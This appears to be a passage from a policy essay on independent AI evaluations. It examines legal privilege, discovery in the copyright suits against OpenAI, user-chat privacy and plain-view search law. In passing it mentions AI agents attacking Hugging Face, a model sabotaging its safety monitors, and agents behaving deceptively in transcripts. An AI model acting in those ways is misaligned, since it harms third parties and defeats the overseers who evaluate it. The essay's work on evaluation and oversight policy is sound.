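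*Court Upholds Privilege in Internal Investigations* (Heller, Ongun and colleagues, 2025) describes a later ruling that was more favorable to companies. A federal appeals court protected documents from two investigations that the utility FirstEnergy had begun after federal prosecutors brought charges in a corruption case. According to McGuireWoods' *Sixth Circuit Reaffirms Privilege and Work Product Principles for High-Stakes Internal Investigations* (2025), the court held that later business uses do not defeat privilege. This is in some tension with the Capital One ruling, but the facts also differed. Lawyers led FirstEnergy's investigations in response to a legal threat, whereas Capital One had bought Mandiant's services before the breach.

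Most AI evaluations are more like Mandiant's report than FirstEnergy's investigations. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI could reasonably have expected lawsuits. But METR's investigators would have written much the same account even without the prospect of a lawsuit, because they wanted to tell the public what had happened. Their private report to OpenAI would probably fail the Capital One test too.

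### Experts who help a lawyer

A company could instead try to bring an outside expert within attorney-client privilege, using the rule from the Kovel case. Kovel, a former tax agent, did accounting work for a tax law firm. In 1961 a grand jury investigating one of the firm's clients asked him about his dealings with the client. He refused to answer, and a judge sentenced him to a year in prison for contempt.

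The appeals court set the sentence aside and sent the case back for more facts. Friendly compared an accountant to an interpreter. A lawyer whose client speaks only a foreign language needs a translator, and the translator's presence does not destroy the privilege. Accounts are a foreign language to many lawyers, so the privilege also covers an accountant who helps the lawyer understand the client. It does not apply if the client wants the accountant's own advice.

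Later courts have kept the rule narrow. In *United States v. Ackert* (Leval, 1999), a Goldman Sachs banker, David Ackert, had pitched a tax-saving investment to the film company Paramount, whose tax lawyer then contacted him several times to understand the details. Seven years later the tax authorities summoned Ackert to testify about those conversations, and Paramount claimed privilege. The court assumed that the lawyer had needed the information to advise Paramount, but still rejected the claim because Ackert had told the lawyer things that Paramount did not know, and so was not acting as an interpreter. McGuireWoods (2025) notes that translators and interpreters are usually the only outside helpers of a client whom the privilege covers.

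An evaluator who explains to a company's lawyer what a log entry means has a role similar to Kovel's. An evaluator who tells the lawyer whether a model would sabotage its monitors is much closer to Ackert, because the lawyer is learning something the company didn't know, which is the purpose of most evaluations. Some courts also treat consultants as part of the client if they do the work of employees. Embedded evaluators may have access like an employee's, but a company cannot easily make this argument in court while telling the public that its evaluators are independent.

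### Showing a regulator and nobody else

Companies under investigation often want to show the government their lawyers' work, since cooperation may earn them better treatment. But people suing them may then demand the same papers. *Court Rejects Selective Waiver Doctrine for Privileged Materials* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2012) calls this an apparent "no-win dilemma". Selective waiver would solve it by letting a company show privileged material to a regulator and still withhold it from everyone else.

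A federal appeals court accepted the idea in 1978. Diversified Industries, a metals company, may have kept a slush fund for bribing its customers' purchasing agents. Its board had a law firm investigate, and the company later gave the firm's report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which had subpoenaed it. Weatherhead, a customer, then sued, alleging that Diversified had bribed its staff to accept inferior copper, and asked for the report. Heaney (1978), in *Diversified Industries Inc v. H Meredith*, held that the company had made only a "limited waiver" and could still refuse Weatherhead. Otherwise, he reasoned, companies might stop hiring independent lawyers to investigate them. (Two of his colleagues pointed out that Weatherhead had by then got the information anyway, through the SEC.)

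The court in *Pacific Pictures* reached the opposite result, in a dispute over the rights to Superman. Marc Toberoff, a film producer and lawyer, was working with the heirs of Superman's creators. A lawyer who had briefly worked for him copied the files and sent them to D.C. Comics, which was fighting the heirs over the rights. Toberoff asked federal prosecutors to investigate. At his request, they subpoenaed the documents, and they promised in a letter not to give them to anyone outside government unless the law or a court required it. He handed them all over unredacted. D.C. Comics then asked for the same documents, arguing that he had waived any privilege, and the court agreed.

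O'Scannlain's reasoning is persuasive. Selective waiver only encourages clients to be frank with the government, so it does not serve the privilege's purpose of encouraging them to be frank with their lawyers. Heaney's fear had also proved groundless, because companies kept hiring outside investigators and cooperating with the government in places where courts rejected selective waiver. Every other federal appeals court to consider the idea since 1978 had rejected it. The prosecutors' letter did not help Toberoff either, because a promise of confidentiality made after a client has spoken to a lawyer cannot have encouraged the client to speak. The same objection could be raised against an evaluator's confidentiality agreement.

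Congress has made an exception for banks. Under 12 U.S.C. 1828(x), quoted in JD Supra's *What's Privilege Got to Do With It*, a bank can submit information to a federal banking agency, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a state bank supervisor or a foreign banking authority in the course of supervision without losing any privilege it can claim against everyone else. Bank regulators can interview a bank's in-house lawyers in full. Lathrop GPM's *Protection for Privileged Information Disclosed to CFPB Clarified* explains that a related provision lets agencies share the material with one another without waiving the privilege.

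The four regulators that received Mandiant's report all fall within this law, so sending it to them could not by itself have waived privilege. The law did not help Capital One, because it only preserves existing privilege and the report was never privileged. It would not protect an AI company's disclosures to METR or any government's AI institute, because none of them is a bank supervisor. A draft of the *Federal Rules of Evidence* would have extended selective waiver to disclosures to federal agencies in general, but the final rules left it out.

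### Getting a document back

Large lawsuits can involve millions of documents, and lawyers sometimes hand over privileged ones by mistake. Clawback rules let them demand the documents back. Under Rule 502(b) of the *Federal Rules of Evidence* (U.S. Government Publishing Office, 2023), a company keeps its privilege if it disclosed the documents inadvertently, had taken reasonable steps to prevent the disclosure, and promptly took reasonable steps to correct the error. Screening documents with good software may count as a reasonable step.

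Rule 502(b) applies only to disclosures made in a federal proceeding or to a federal office or agency. If a company accidentally shows a lawyer's message to a private evaluator, a court would have to apply older law, on which judges disagreed. Most asked whether the company had been careless, but a few held that any accidental disclosure waived the privilege, and a few held that none did. State law may also decide the question.

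Rule 502(d) offers stronger protection. It lets a federal judge order that a disclosure connected with the case before the court does not waive privilege or work-product protection, in that case or any other federal or state proceeding. A company with such an order does not have to prove that it was careful. Orrick's *Guarding Against Privilege Waiver in Federal Investigations* (2016) quotes a judge who thought that failing to get such an order was "akin to malpractice".

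A voluntary evaluation, however, usually takes place without a lawsuit, so no judge can make the order. A judge in a later lawsuit could not protect the earlier disclosures, because the rule covers only disclosures connected with that judge's own case. A company that is already in court could ask its judge to cover an evaluation, but it would have to show that the evaluation was connected with the lawsuit. The company and the evaluator can and should sign their own clawback agreement, but it would bind only the two of them.

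### An evaluator opens the lawyers' thread

Suppose an evaluator is studying why a monitor failed and has permission to read an engineering team's message channel. In one thread, an engineer describes the failure, a manager asks a company lawyer whether the company must tell its customers, and the lawyer answers. A second lawyer then attaches a memo about how to defend against a lawsuit that one customer has threatened.

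| What the evaluator reads | Protection beforehand | Position afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer's description | Privileged if she wrote it to get legal advice, but the failure itself never is | The message is at risk, and customers can question her about the failure either way |
| The manager's question and the lawyer's answer | Attorney-client privilege | Probably lost if the company knowingly opened the thread, uncertain if it did so by mistake |
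| The memo about the threatened lawsuit | Work product, and probably attorney-client privilege | Work-product protection probably survives if the evaluator keeps the memo confidential |
| The monitor's logs | None | None |

The thread may have been in trouble before the evaluator arrived. Heaney's test for employees' messages required the company to keep them to people who needed to know their contents, and a channel with several hundred engineers in it would be hard to defend on that basis. (The rules also vary by country. In EU competition cases, for example, messages with in-house lawyers generally have no protection at all.)

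Customers, shareholders or competitors who sue the company could subpoena the evaluator's notes without accusing the evaluator of anything. So could a grand jury or a regulator such as the Federal Trade Commission. Lawyers' messages are an obvious target, as the copyright suits against OpenAI have shown. Taking no notes only partly solves the problem, because a court can also make the evaluator's staff testify, as Ackert had to. Destroying notes after a subpoena arrives can be a crime.

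A contract can do much to prevent this. It can exclude the lawyers' channels, or have a filter team that takes no part in the evaluation remove protected messages first. It can require an evaluator who sees a lawyer's name to stop reading, report it, return any copies and not use their contents. These terms would limit the damage and help the company show a judge that it had been careful. The contract can also require the evaluator to warn the company about a subpoena in time for it to object, much as OpenAI's 2025 testing agreements did.

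But a contract between two parties cannot take away a plaintiff's right to evidence or allow an evaluator to defy a valid court order. Nor can it make an ordinary safety report privileged by labeling it "privileged". Redacting the lawyer's answer from the public report hides it from readers, but does not undo any waiver that occurred when the evaluator read the thread.

### Whether evaluations should have a privilege of their own

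Under current law, a company's safest legal course is to keep evaluators away from its lawyers and to include its lawyers in as many sensitive conversations as possible. This is bad for safety, because a lawyer's presence in a thread gives the company a respectable reason to withhold it from evaluators. Brundage and colleagues already complain that even the best outside AI assessments use much less non-public information than audits in more established industries do.

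Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* describes a March 2024 open letter, with more than 350 signatories, that called for a safe harbour for people who test AI systems. This would protect researchers from losing their accounts or facing a lawsuit for testing a model in good faith, but it would not stop anyone from subpoenaing their notes.

Congress could create a broad privilege that prevents anyone suing the company from obtaining an evaluator's notes and findings. It did something similar in 2005 for hospitals that report medical errors to patient-safety organisations, though patients' original records stay available. Courts could also create such a privilege, since Rule 501 lets them develop privilege law case by case, but they probably won't. The Supreme Court refused in 1990 to create one for universities' tenure reviews, and O'Scannlain thought such choices belonged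 mainly to legislatures.

Supporters of a broad privilege could argue that it would make evaluators and engineers more candid. An evaluator who expects a plaintiff's lawyer to read the report may write vaguely, or deliver the worst news by phone. Engineers would also have less reason to fear that an honest answer will be used in court.

But an evaluation privilege would have a very serious drawback, because after an accident the evaluator's report might be the only independent account of what the company knew. A company could invite an evaluator in after every disaster and then tell the court that the results were privileged. Heaney acknowledged a similar worry about corporate privilege, that companies would send most of their communications through lawyers. An evaluation privilege would give them a second way to shield information. There is also little sign that companies need a privilege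 to encourage them to grant access. OpenAI and Anthropic both gave METR deep access in 2026 without one.

A better idea is a narrow law, modelled on the one for banks, providing only that a company does not waive an existing privilege by showing material to a qualified independent evaluator. Logs, transcripts and the evaluator's own findings would stay as available to a court as they are now. People suing the company would lose very little, because without the law a careful company would not show the lawyers' thread to anyone. They would lose access mainly in the occasional case where a careless company had shown privileged material to an evaluator.

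Such a law would need two limits. If a company cites a favourable evaluation in its defence, it should have to disclose any privileged material on the same subject that the evaluator relied on, since it would be unfair to show the court only the helpful material. The law also should not stop an evaluator from warning the authorities about a serious danger.

Even then, an evaluator might learn from a lawyer's memo that managers had known about a fault for months, and be unable to publish that fact. The evaluator could still look for the fault in the logs and report what it found there. If the memo was the only evidence of what the managers knew, the public would not find out, but under the present rules the evaluator would probably never have seen the memo.

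## The copyright suits against OpenAI: user chats, training data and lawyers' messages

OpenAI's embedded assessors have no access to its internal Slack messages, but newspapers and authors suing the company have obtained some of them by court order. The plaintiffs have also searched its training data and received millions of user conversations. They want evidence against OpenAI, which fought much of this access.

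The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, and its case is now grouped with others in the federal court in Manhattan. The plaintiffs, who are news organisations and authors, say that OpenAI copied their work without permission to train its models. The newspapers also say that ChatGPT sometimes reproduces their articles. OpenAI's main defence is fair use, a rule that allows some copying without permission. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang settles disputes about evidence, and District Judge Sidney Stein can overturn her rulings only if they are clearly wrong or contrary to law.

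### A locked room in San Francisco

OpenAI first let outsiders see its training data in 2024, in a separate California case that Sarah Silverman and other authors had brought. Under the terms Futurism describes, the authors' representatives worked in a secure room at OpenAI's San Francisco office, on a computer with no internet connection. They could take notes, but they could not copy any data or bring in their own electronics.

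OpenAI proposed a similar room for the New York cases that September. The newspapers give their side of what followed in News Plaintiffs (2026), their request for sanctions against OpenAI. OpenAI told the court that it had no tools for searching the training data efficiently, so the newspapers would have to search it themselves on OpenAI's laptops. Their lawyers and experts repeatedly flew across the country to do so.

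The Southern District of New York's *Proposed Modified Stipulated Protective Order* (2025), which Wang signed for the authors' cases, shows how detailed such rules can be. It left training data to a separate protocol that the two sides were still negotiating, but it set these rules for source code:

- The inspecting side gives five business days' notice and works on a computer with no network connection.
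- Only outside lawyers and up to three outside experts may look at the code, and they must leave their phones and storage devices outside.
- They may type notes containing the names of functions and variables, but may not copy a line of code into them.
- They may print a reasonable amount for court papers, up to 50 consecutive pages, and the company can object.
- The company may watch them only from outside the room, and only to check that nobody is copying or transmitting the code.

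The last rule would suit AI evaluations better than having company employees sit in on the work.

The order also requires a lawyer who hires an expert to check that the expert has never worked for OpenAI or a direct competitor, has never consulted for a competitor, and does not expect to do either. Any company that develops AI to sell or offer to the public counts as a competitor, so many good experts will fail the check. If the expert passes, the lawyer signs a declaration that need not name the expert. Otherwise the lawyer must name the expert and explain the problem, and OpenAI has ten days to ask the court to intervene. By contrast, OpenAI's agreement with Transluce lets OpenAI itself approve each embedded employee.

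### The erased search results

The newspapers complained of nearly a dozen disruptions in their first week of searching. They said OpenAI had refused to install some of their software and had shut down searches that were still running. On November 20, 2024, they told the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased all the programs and search results the newspapers had stored on one of the machines. OpenAI replied that the problem came from a configuration change the newspapers had requested, and that there was no reason to think any files were lost. The two sides then spent another three months negotiating over searches that OpenAI would run.

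Even if OpenAI's explanation is right, the arrangement was risky because the newspapers couldn't take data out of the room, so their results stayed on a machine OpenAI controlled. Transluce will also work on OpenAI's devices and faces the same risk. Keeping an encrypted copy in escrow with a neutral party could protect search results as well as notes.

In June 2024 OpenAI emailed the newspapers a list of search terms for its internal files. One of the terms, "Giraffe", led them to Project Giraffe, an internal effort to study how models reproduce copyrighted text. According to the News Plaintiffs, the project had produced tools for searching both the training data and users' chats, although OpenAI kept telling the court that such searches were impractical.

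They say OpenAI's witness, Vincent Monaco, confirmed this in April 2026. He was testifying for the second time, after Wang found that he had not prepared properly for the first. OpenAI had told the court that Giraffe was designed to answer a different question from the newspapers', though it conceded that the two questions were closely related. Much of Monaco's testimony is redacted in the public version of the newspapers' motion, so outsiders can't easily judge who is right.

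### Chats that users had deleted

In January 2025 the newspapers asked the court to stop OpenAI from deleting chats that might contain their articles. OpenAI replied that it could not identify those chats. On May 13, *Order* (Wang, 2025) required OpenAI to keep all the chat data it would otherwise delete, including conversations that users had deleted, which OpenAI normally keeps for 30 days.

Law360's *OpenAI* (2025) reports that the company called this an "unprecedented" violation of privacy. It had a point, since someone who deletes a chat about a medical diagnosis reasonably expects it to disappear. But the order was so broad partly because OpenAI had said it could not make a narrower selection. If the newspapers are right about Giraffe, millions of people's deleted chats stayed on OpenAI's servers because the company had misdescribed its own software.

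As of September 26, 2025, OpenAI no longer had to keep new chats, with some exceptions, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights* (2025). The two sides had agreed to end the requirement, and the court approved their agreement in October.

### Twenty million conversations

The newspapers also wanted to read chats to see how often ChatGPT reproduced their work. They asked for 120 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI offered 20 million, which the newspapers accepted as a start. The law firm Anderson Kill notes that the sample left out deleted chats, temporary chats and business customers' chats. These exclusions protected the people who had taken the most trouble to keep their chats private, but made the sample less representative.

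OpenAI then proposed to search the 20 million conversations itself and hand over only those that involved the newspapers' work. *Order* (Wang, 2025), issued on November 7, 2025, required it to hand over all of them. OpenAI had spent months removing identifying details, and Wang wrote that it had not explained why this and the protective order were insufficient. She also pointed out that a California judge had made Anthropic hand over an entire sample of 5 million records in another copyright case.

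OpenAI first objected in a *Memorandum of Law* (2025) filed on November 24, which argued that more than 99.99% of the chats had nothing to do with the newspapers' claims. In December, its second *Memorandum of Law* (2025) called the order "one of the largest transfers of private personal information ever ordered" by a federal district court and complained that the users had no chance to object. News Plaintiffs (2025) had already dismissed the privacy concern as a pretext.

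Wang refused to change her decision. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) summarises her reasons. Chats that don't reproduce any articles can still be relevant to fair use, and users had three protections: the small size of the sample compared with the tens of billions of chats OpenAI holds, the removal of identifying details, and the protective order.

Stein upheld her orders on January 5, 2026. OpenAI had relied on a case about wiretapped phone calls, but Stein thought users had a weaker privacy interest in chats they "voluntarily disclosed to OpenAI" (quoted in Pearl Cohen, *OpenAI must produce millions of user conversation logs in discovery*). He also found no precedent requiring a court to choose the least burdensome method.

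The comparison with wiretaps is partly fair, because people on a tapped line don't know they are being recorded. But users who confide in a chatbot have not agreed to let a newspaper's lawyers read their messages, and evaluators should not assume that users have agreed to let them read those messages either.

OpenAI's later use of the sample supports Wang on relevance. In September 2026 it told the court that the 20 million chats contained only 24 verbatim reproductions, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* (2026). Interpreting that count requires knowing how many chats OpenAI searched. At the same rate, 20 billion chats would contain about 24,000 reproductions, and more counting close paraphrases.

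But the newspapers could have learned that total without reading everyone's chats. A neutral expert could have searched all 20 million, reported how many matched, and handed over only the matches and a small random sample to check what the search had missed. The newspapers had good reason not to want OpenAI to run the search, but that reason is a weaker argument against having a neutral expert run it.

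### What removing names leaves behind

Software that removes identifying details looks mainly for things like names, addresses and account numbers. It is much worse at catching ordinary sentences that identify someone only when read together.

Imagine a woman tells ChatGPT her name and the name of the small island where she is the only vet. She writes that she has been taking ketamine from the surgery since her husband drowned in March, and asks what to tell an inspector who is coming. The software deletes both names, but anyone from the island who reads the chat will still know who she is. A stranger could probably find her by searching news reports for the drowning, and the people receiving these chats work for newspapers.

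None of the remaining details identifies her by itself. Thousands of people are vets and many people have lost a husband, but very few are widowed vets, and only one of them works on that island. To hide her, the software would have to delete the job, the island, the ferry and the drowning, which would leave almost nothing. This danger has been familiar since 2006, when AOL released about 20 million search queries with numbers in place of users' names. New York Times reporters soon identified one user from her searches.

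Deleting much more also removes evidence of copying, because news articles are full of the names that a redaction tool strips out. Before OpenAI delivered the 20 million chats in December 2025, it used an AI tool to make more than 19 billion redactions, or roughly a thousand per chat. Wang called the result "unusable". OpenAI delivered a version with fewer redactions on January 22, 2026, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence. The News Plaintiffs say that this version still hid many mentions of their own names and websites.

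No amount of redaction makes free text both safe and useful, so it is better to redact the obvious identifiers and put more effort into controlling who reads the rest.

### Who protects the users

The main safeguard is the protective order. The version in the authors' cases (the newspapers have a separate one) lets recipients use confidential material only for the lawsuit, and never for a business purpose. This matters especially when the recipient is a newspaper, because a lawyer who finds a senator's confession in a chat cannot pass it to the newsroom. Most of the opposing company's staff also cannot see material in the stricter categories. Belanger (2026), in *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs*, reports that the plaintiffs may search the chats but may not copy or print irrelevant ones.

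The order requires recipients to keep personal data secure, and to return or destroy confidential material within 60 days of the end of the case. They may keep archived copies of court papers and their own working documents, even if these quote a chat. If the data is stolen, recipients must tell the company that supplied it, but the order does not require anyone to tell the users.

The users also have no lawyer in the case. OpenAI argued for their privacy, but it had its own reasons for wanting the chats kept secret, so the judges had grounds to discount its arguments. Companies get more protection under the order in the authors' case. If OpenAI must hand over a supplier's information that it agreed to keep confidential, the supplier gets notice and 14 days to object. The court can't give twenty million users a hearing each, but it could appoint one lawyer to argue for all of them. An AI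 company could do much the same before an evaluation by asking a privacy specialist who is independent of both the company and the evaluator to review the plan.

On March 9, 2026, Magistrate Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more collections, of 78 million and 10 million chats. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026) quotes her instruction that the two sides agree on how to protect users' privacy. *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) reports that they were to discuss this at a settlement conference. The conference was confidential, so the users could not follow the discussion.

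Two months later OpenAI said that the collection of 78 million chats had been on the inspection machine since April 2025. If so, its opponents had access to those chats for over a year, apparently without realising it. The newspapers accuse OpenAI of hiding the collection in plain sight. OpenAI may equally have lost track of what it had put there, which would be more worrying for the users. It had already removed identifying details from these chats, but the episode shows why a company should list a machine's contents before giving outsiders access.

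### The deleted books and the lawyers' messages

In 2018 an OpenAI employee downloaded books from Library Genesis (LibGen), an online library of pirated copies. OpenAI turned them into the datasets Books1 and Books2, which it used to train GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. It deleted both datasets in mid-2022. The authors suing OpenAI want to know why, because evidence that OpenAI knew it was breaking the law could raise the damages to as much as $150,000 per work.

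*Opinion & Order* (Stein, 2026) recounts how OpenAI's explanation for deleting the datasets changed. In March 2024, OpenAI's lawyers told the authors suing it that it had deleted them "due to their non-use". In January 2025, in-house lawyer Michael Trinh testified that lawyers had taken part in the decision, and OpenAI's counsel stopped him from saying more. In June, the company withdrew its statement about non-use. By the end of July, it was saying that it did not believe it had any non-privileged reasons for the deletion.

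Wang ruled first on the ordinary messages, ordering OpenAI on October 1, 2025 to hand over most of the disputed Slack messages and emails, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (2025) reports. OpenAI's lawyers had access to a Slack channel originally called "excise-libgen", but Wang found that most of the messages were "plainly devoid of any request for legal advice", as quoted in Ars Technica's *OpenAI desperate to avoid explaining why it deleted pirated book datasets*. In one batch, a lawyer's only contribution was to suggest renaming the channel.

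In November Wang went further and ruled that OpenAI had waived its privilege. Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025) explains that this covered 2022 communications with in-house lawyers about the deletion and about LibGen. Stein overturned the ruling on February 6, 2026.

Wang had reasoned that if every reason for the deletion was privileged, OpenAI disclosed privileged information by citing non-use. Stein replied that the statement revealed nothing a lawyer had said, so it was never privileged and disclosing it could not waive privilege.

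She had also faulted OpenAI for making its claims a "moving target". Stein had told OpenAI at a January hearing that "it's not a good look", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Bid to Shield Lawyer Messages Vexes Copyright Judge* (2026). He nevertheless found that OpenAI had consistently claimed privilege over its conversations with lawyers about the deletion. Its later wording was "inartful", and its counsel had been wrong to stop Trinh from answering a factual question, but neither justified taking the privilege away.

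Wang's remaining argument was that OpenAI, by denying that it had infringed copyright wilfully, had claimed to have acted in good faith, which would entitle the authors to see what its lawyers had told it. Stein held that the authors have to prove wilfulness, and that OpenAI may deny it without asserting that it believed its conduct was legal. OpenAI has promised not to make that assertion, but it could still lose the privilege if its employees testified that they had thought the copying was lawful.

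The authors also invoked the crime-fraud exception, which removes privilege from communications that a client uses to commit or conceal a crime or fraud. Wang read a sample of the documents in private and rejected this argument. The messages about the deletion came years after the download, so they could not have helped OpenAI carry it out. Stein agreed. He added that OpenAI had recovered copies of the datasets and given them to the authors, which made it harder to argue that the deletion was a cover-up. (The authors say the copies are incomplete.)

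Stein's ruling is better than Wang's, including for evaluators. Under Wang's approach, a company that gave an evaluator an ordinary business reason for deleting a dataset might have had to show its lawyers' files to anyone who sued it, so companies would have stopped giving reasons. Evaluators can now tell a nervous company that it can safely share facts and business reasons, as long as nobody repeats the legal advice. They can also cite Wang's October order if a company withholds an entire Slack channel because a lawyer belongs to it.

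### A judge to complain to

When the newspapers and the authors disputed OpenAI's claims, Wang could read the messages herself and order OpenAI's witness to testify again. But if OpenAI tells an embedded assessor that a channel is full of legal advice, the assessor can only accept the claim or publish a complaint.

The protective order in the authors' case also limits what a company can call confidential. OpenAI may mark only the parts of a document whose disclosure would cause harm or break the law, and it must withdraw any label it finds to be wrong. The other side can challenge any label. The two sides must discuss the challenge within seven days, and if they still disagree, the judge decides. A party that wants to keep a court filing secret must also justify that to the judge. Transluce's last resort is instead the Safety and Security Committee, which may well be fair but is part of OpenAI's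 own governance.

The penalties differ most. Anyone who wilfully breaks the protective order risks punishment for contempt of court, whereas a company that sues an evaluator for breach of contract usually gets only money or an order to stop. The court can also punish the company that supplies the data. The News Plaintiffs say OpenAI kept deleting chats after Wang told it to stop, and that it deleted or replaced about a tenth of the 20 million chats in the sample. They have asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample, to treat it as established that ChatGPT systematically reproduces their work, and to make OpenAI pay some of their costs.

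If the court agrees, OpenAI will no longer be able to use its figure of 24 reproductions. MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the newspapers want an "end run around proving their case". The last briefs on whether to decide the main issues without a trial were due on November 6, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Summary judgment briefing gets pushed back in OpenAI MDL suit* (2026). The court does not appear to have ruled on those issues or on sanctions by early December.

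The process is slow and expensive. The newspapers count at least fourteen motions and eleven hearings before they asked for sanctions, and OpenAI says it has spent millions of dollars on supplying evidence. A safety evaluation that took three years would be useless, because the model would be obsolete. METR can publish what it finds, but the newspapers have to submit their findings to the court, and the public often sees a redacted version.

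A protective order cannot always keep a secret within one lawsuit. In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to give the newspapers and authors portions of the private journal of its president, Greg Brockman. The journal had come to light in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. The protective order in the authors' case does not cover anything that becomes part of the public record.

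Evaluators could get much of the benefit more cheaply by writing an arbitrator into their contracts. A retired judge could read a disputed redaction or a supposedly privileged thread in private and rule within a week. The contract could require the company to pay a fixed sum for data it deletes or delivers late, and let the evaluator publish the arbitrator's decision. Courts usually enforce arbitrators' awards, so a company could not simply ignore one.

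## The baseball drug tests: evidence seized by chance

The lawyers who read ChatGPT users' conversations may use them only for the lawsuit. American police are less restricted. If officers with a warrant for one thing come across evidence of a different crime, they can usually seize it, and prosecutors can use it. Courts developed this rule for physical searches, such as those of houses and filing cabinets, and judges have struggled to apply it to computers. One of the fullest arguments about how it should apply concerned a list of baseball players who had failed drug tests.

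### Ten names and a directory called Tracey

In 2002 Major League Baseball and its players' union agreed to test every player for banned drugs. The only purpose was to learn whether more than 5% would test positive, which would lead to more testing in later seasons. The players were assured that their results would stay anonymous and confidential. A company called Comprehensive Drug Testing ran the programme and kept the list of names and results.

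Federal agents were meanwhile investigating Balco, a California laboratory that they suspected of supplying steroids to players, and they learned that ten players had tested positive. *United States v. Comprehensive Drug Testing, Inc* (2010), a ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, describes how prosecutors then subpoenaed all of the league's drug-testing records. On the day that the company and the union asked a judge to cancel the subpoena, the prosecutors got a search warrant for the ten players' records from a judge in another district.

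Files on a computer can be mislabelled, hidden or encrypted, so the warrant let the agents copy much more than ten records. In return, computer specialists rather than the agents on the case had to do the first sort, and the government had 60 days to return whatever the warrant did not cover.

When the agents arrived in April 2004, the company's staff offered to hand over everything about the ten players. The agents rejected the offer and copied a directory named Tracey, which held thousands of files on hundreds of other baseball players, thirteen other sports organisations and a business that had nothing to do with sport. A specialist made the copy but gave it to the case agent, Jeff Novitzky, who went through it himself. He identified the other players who had tested positive and used what he had learned to get more warrants.

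It is hard to call the discovery of the other players' results accidental. Novitzky had to scroll right in a spreadsheet to see them. Judge Carlos Bea pointed out that Novitzky could have first copied the ten players' rows into a blank spreadsheet, and explained in a footnote how to do this in Microsoft Excel. A prosecutor had admitted in court that the idea was to "briefly peruse" the directory for "anything above and beyond" what the warrant allowed.

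Three trial judges ruled against the government, ordering it to return the extra material or cancelling its later subpoenas. In 2008 an appeals panel mostly sided with the government by two votes to one, finding that it had complied with the warrant's conditions, according to Berkeley Technology Law Journal's *Ninth Circuit Relaxes Electronic Search Procedures* (2010). A panel of eleven judges then reheard the case and ruled for the players in 2009.

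### Plain view on a hard disk

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and generally requires a warrant that states what officers are looking for. Under the plain-view doctrine, officers lawfully searching a place may also seize other things they see there if it is immediately apparent that those things are evidence of a crime. *Fourth Amendment — Plain View Doctrine* (2010), a case note in the Harvard Law Review, gives the usual reason, that the law does not require officers to shield their eyes. Since 1990, the discovery has not had to be accidental.

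Police searching a house for a stolen television may not open a sugar bowl, because a television could not fit inside. Computer files are harder to rule out by looking at their names, since a blackmailer can save his photographs as "pesto.recipe". Agents may therefore have to open every file on a disk to find the ones they want, and can then claim that the contents of each were in plain view. The Ninth Circuit saw that this would reward agents for copying as much as possible, and would in effect turn a warrant for ten people's records into a warrant for everybody's.

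The law professor Orin Kerr had argued that courts would eventually have to abolish the plain view doctrine for computer searches, though he thought it was too early to do so. He repeated the argument in *How the Ninth Circuit Tried To End Plain View for Computer Searches*, a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy.

AI evaluators have the same difficulty with transcripts, because they can't tell whether an agent behaved deceptively without reading what it did. But little of what they find by chance would be "immediately apparent" evidence of a crime. Even the drug tests were doubtful evidence. One appeals judge noted that legal supplements could cause a positive result, and that the crime under investigation was distributing steroids, not using them. The revenue entry in the earlier example would also fail this standard, since it might be an honest correction.

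### Five rules that became advice

The 2009 ruling went well beyond the baseball players. It set out five rules for future computer searches:

1. The government gives up any reliance on plain view.
2. Specialists or an independent third party separate the relevant data from the rest, and tell the investigators nothing about the rest.
3. The government tells the judge how likely it is that someone will destroy the data, and where else it has tried to get it.
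4. The search method looks only for what the warrant covers.
5. The government returns or destroys everything else, and tells the judge what it has kept.

In the Justice Department's *Brief for the United States in Support of Rehearing En Banc* (2009), Elena Kagan, then the government's chief advocate before the Supreme Court, asked all the circuit's judges to rehear the case, a request the government had never made before. She reported that computer searches had stopped in some districts. In one case, federal agents had learned of two people who had filmed themselves raping a four-year-old. The agents did not seek a warrant for the suspects' computers because they feared that the people sorting the files would be unable to tell them about other victims. They passed the case to state police, who did not have to follow the rules.

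In September 2010 the court issued a revised opinion. The players still won, and the judges still rejected the government's plain-view argument on the facts. But the five rules had moved to a concurrence by Chief Judge Alex Kozinski, which only four of the other ten judges joined. Perkins Coie's *Ninth Circuit Revises Ground Rules for Computer Searches* (2010) explains that the rules were now suggestions. Kozinski presented them as a safe harbour, so a search that followed them would be much more likely to survive a challenge.

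### Should investigators have to ignore a crime?

Judge Sandra Ikuta, who dissented, complained that the court was "ordering the government to forget" that many people had committed crimes. One of the trial judges had barred the government from using its notes on the other players, directly or indirectly. Ikuta pointed out that the Supreme Court lets prosecutors use even illegally seized evidence for some purposes, such as questioning witnesses before a grand jury.

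Kagan's brief gives a strong example for Ikuta's side. An agent searching a computer for evidence of illegal sales of the pesticide DDT found a large collection of child pornography and videos the owner had taken of his naked 13-year-old stepdaughter. If the government had given up the right to rely on the plain view doctrine to get the warrant, it might have been unable to prosecute him for this.

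The Harvard note proposes a compromise in which specialists would pick out every document that contains something the warrant covers, and investigators could use any obvious evidence of crime in those documents. This would have done little for the other baseball players, because their results were in the same spreadsheet as those of the ten suspects. They would have had to argue that a positive test does not prove a crime.

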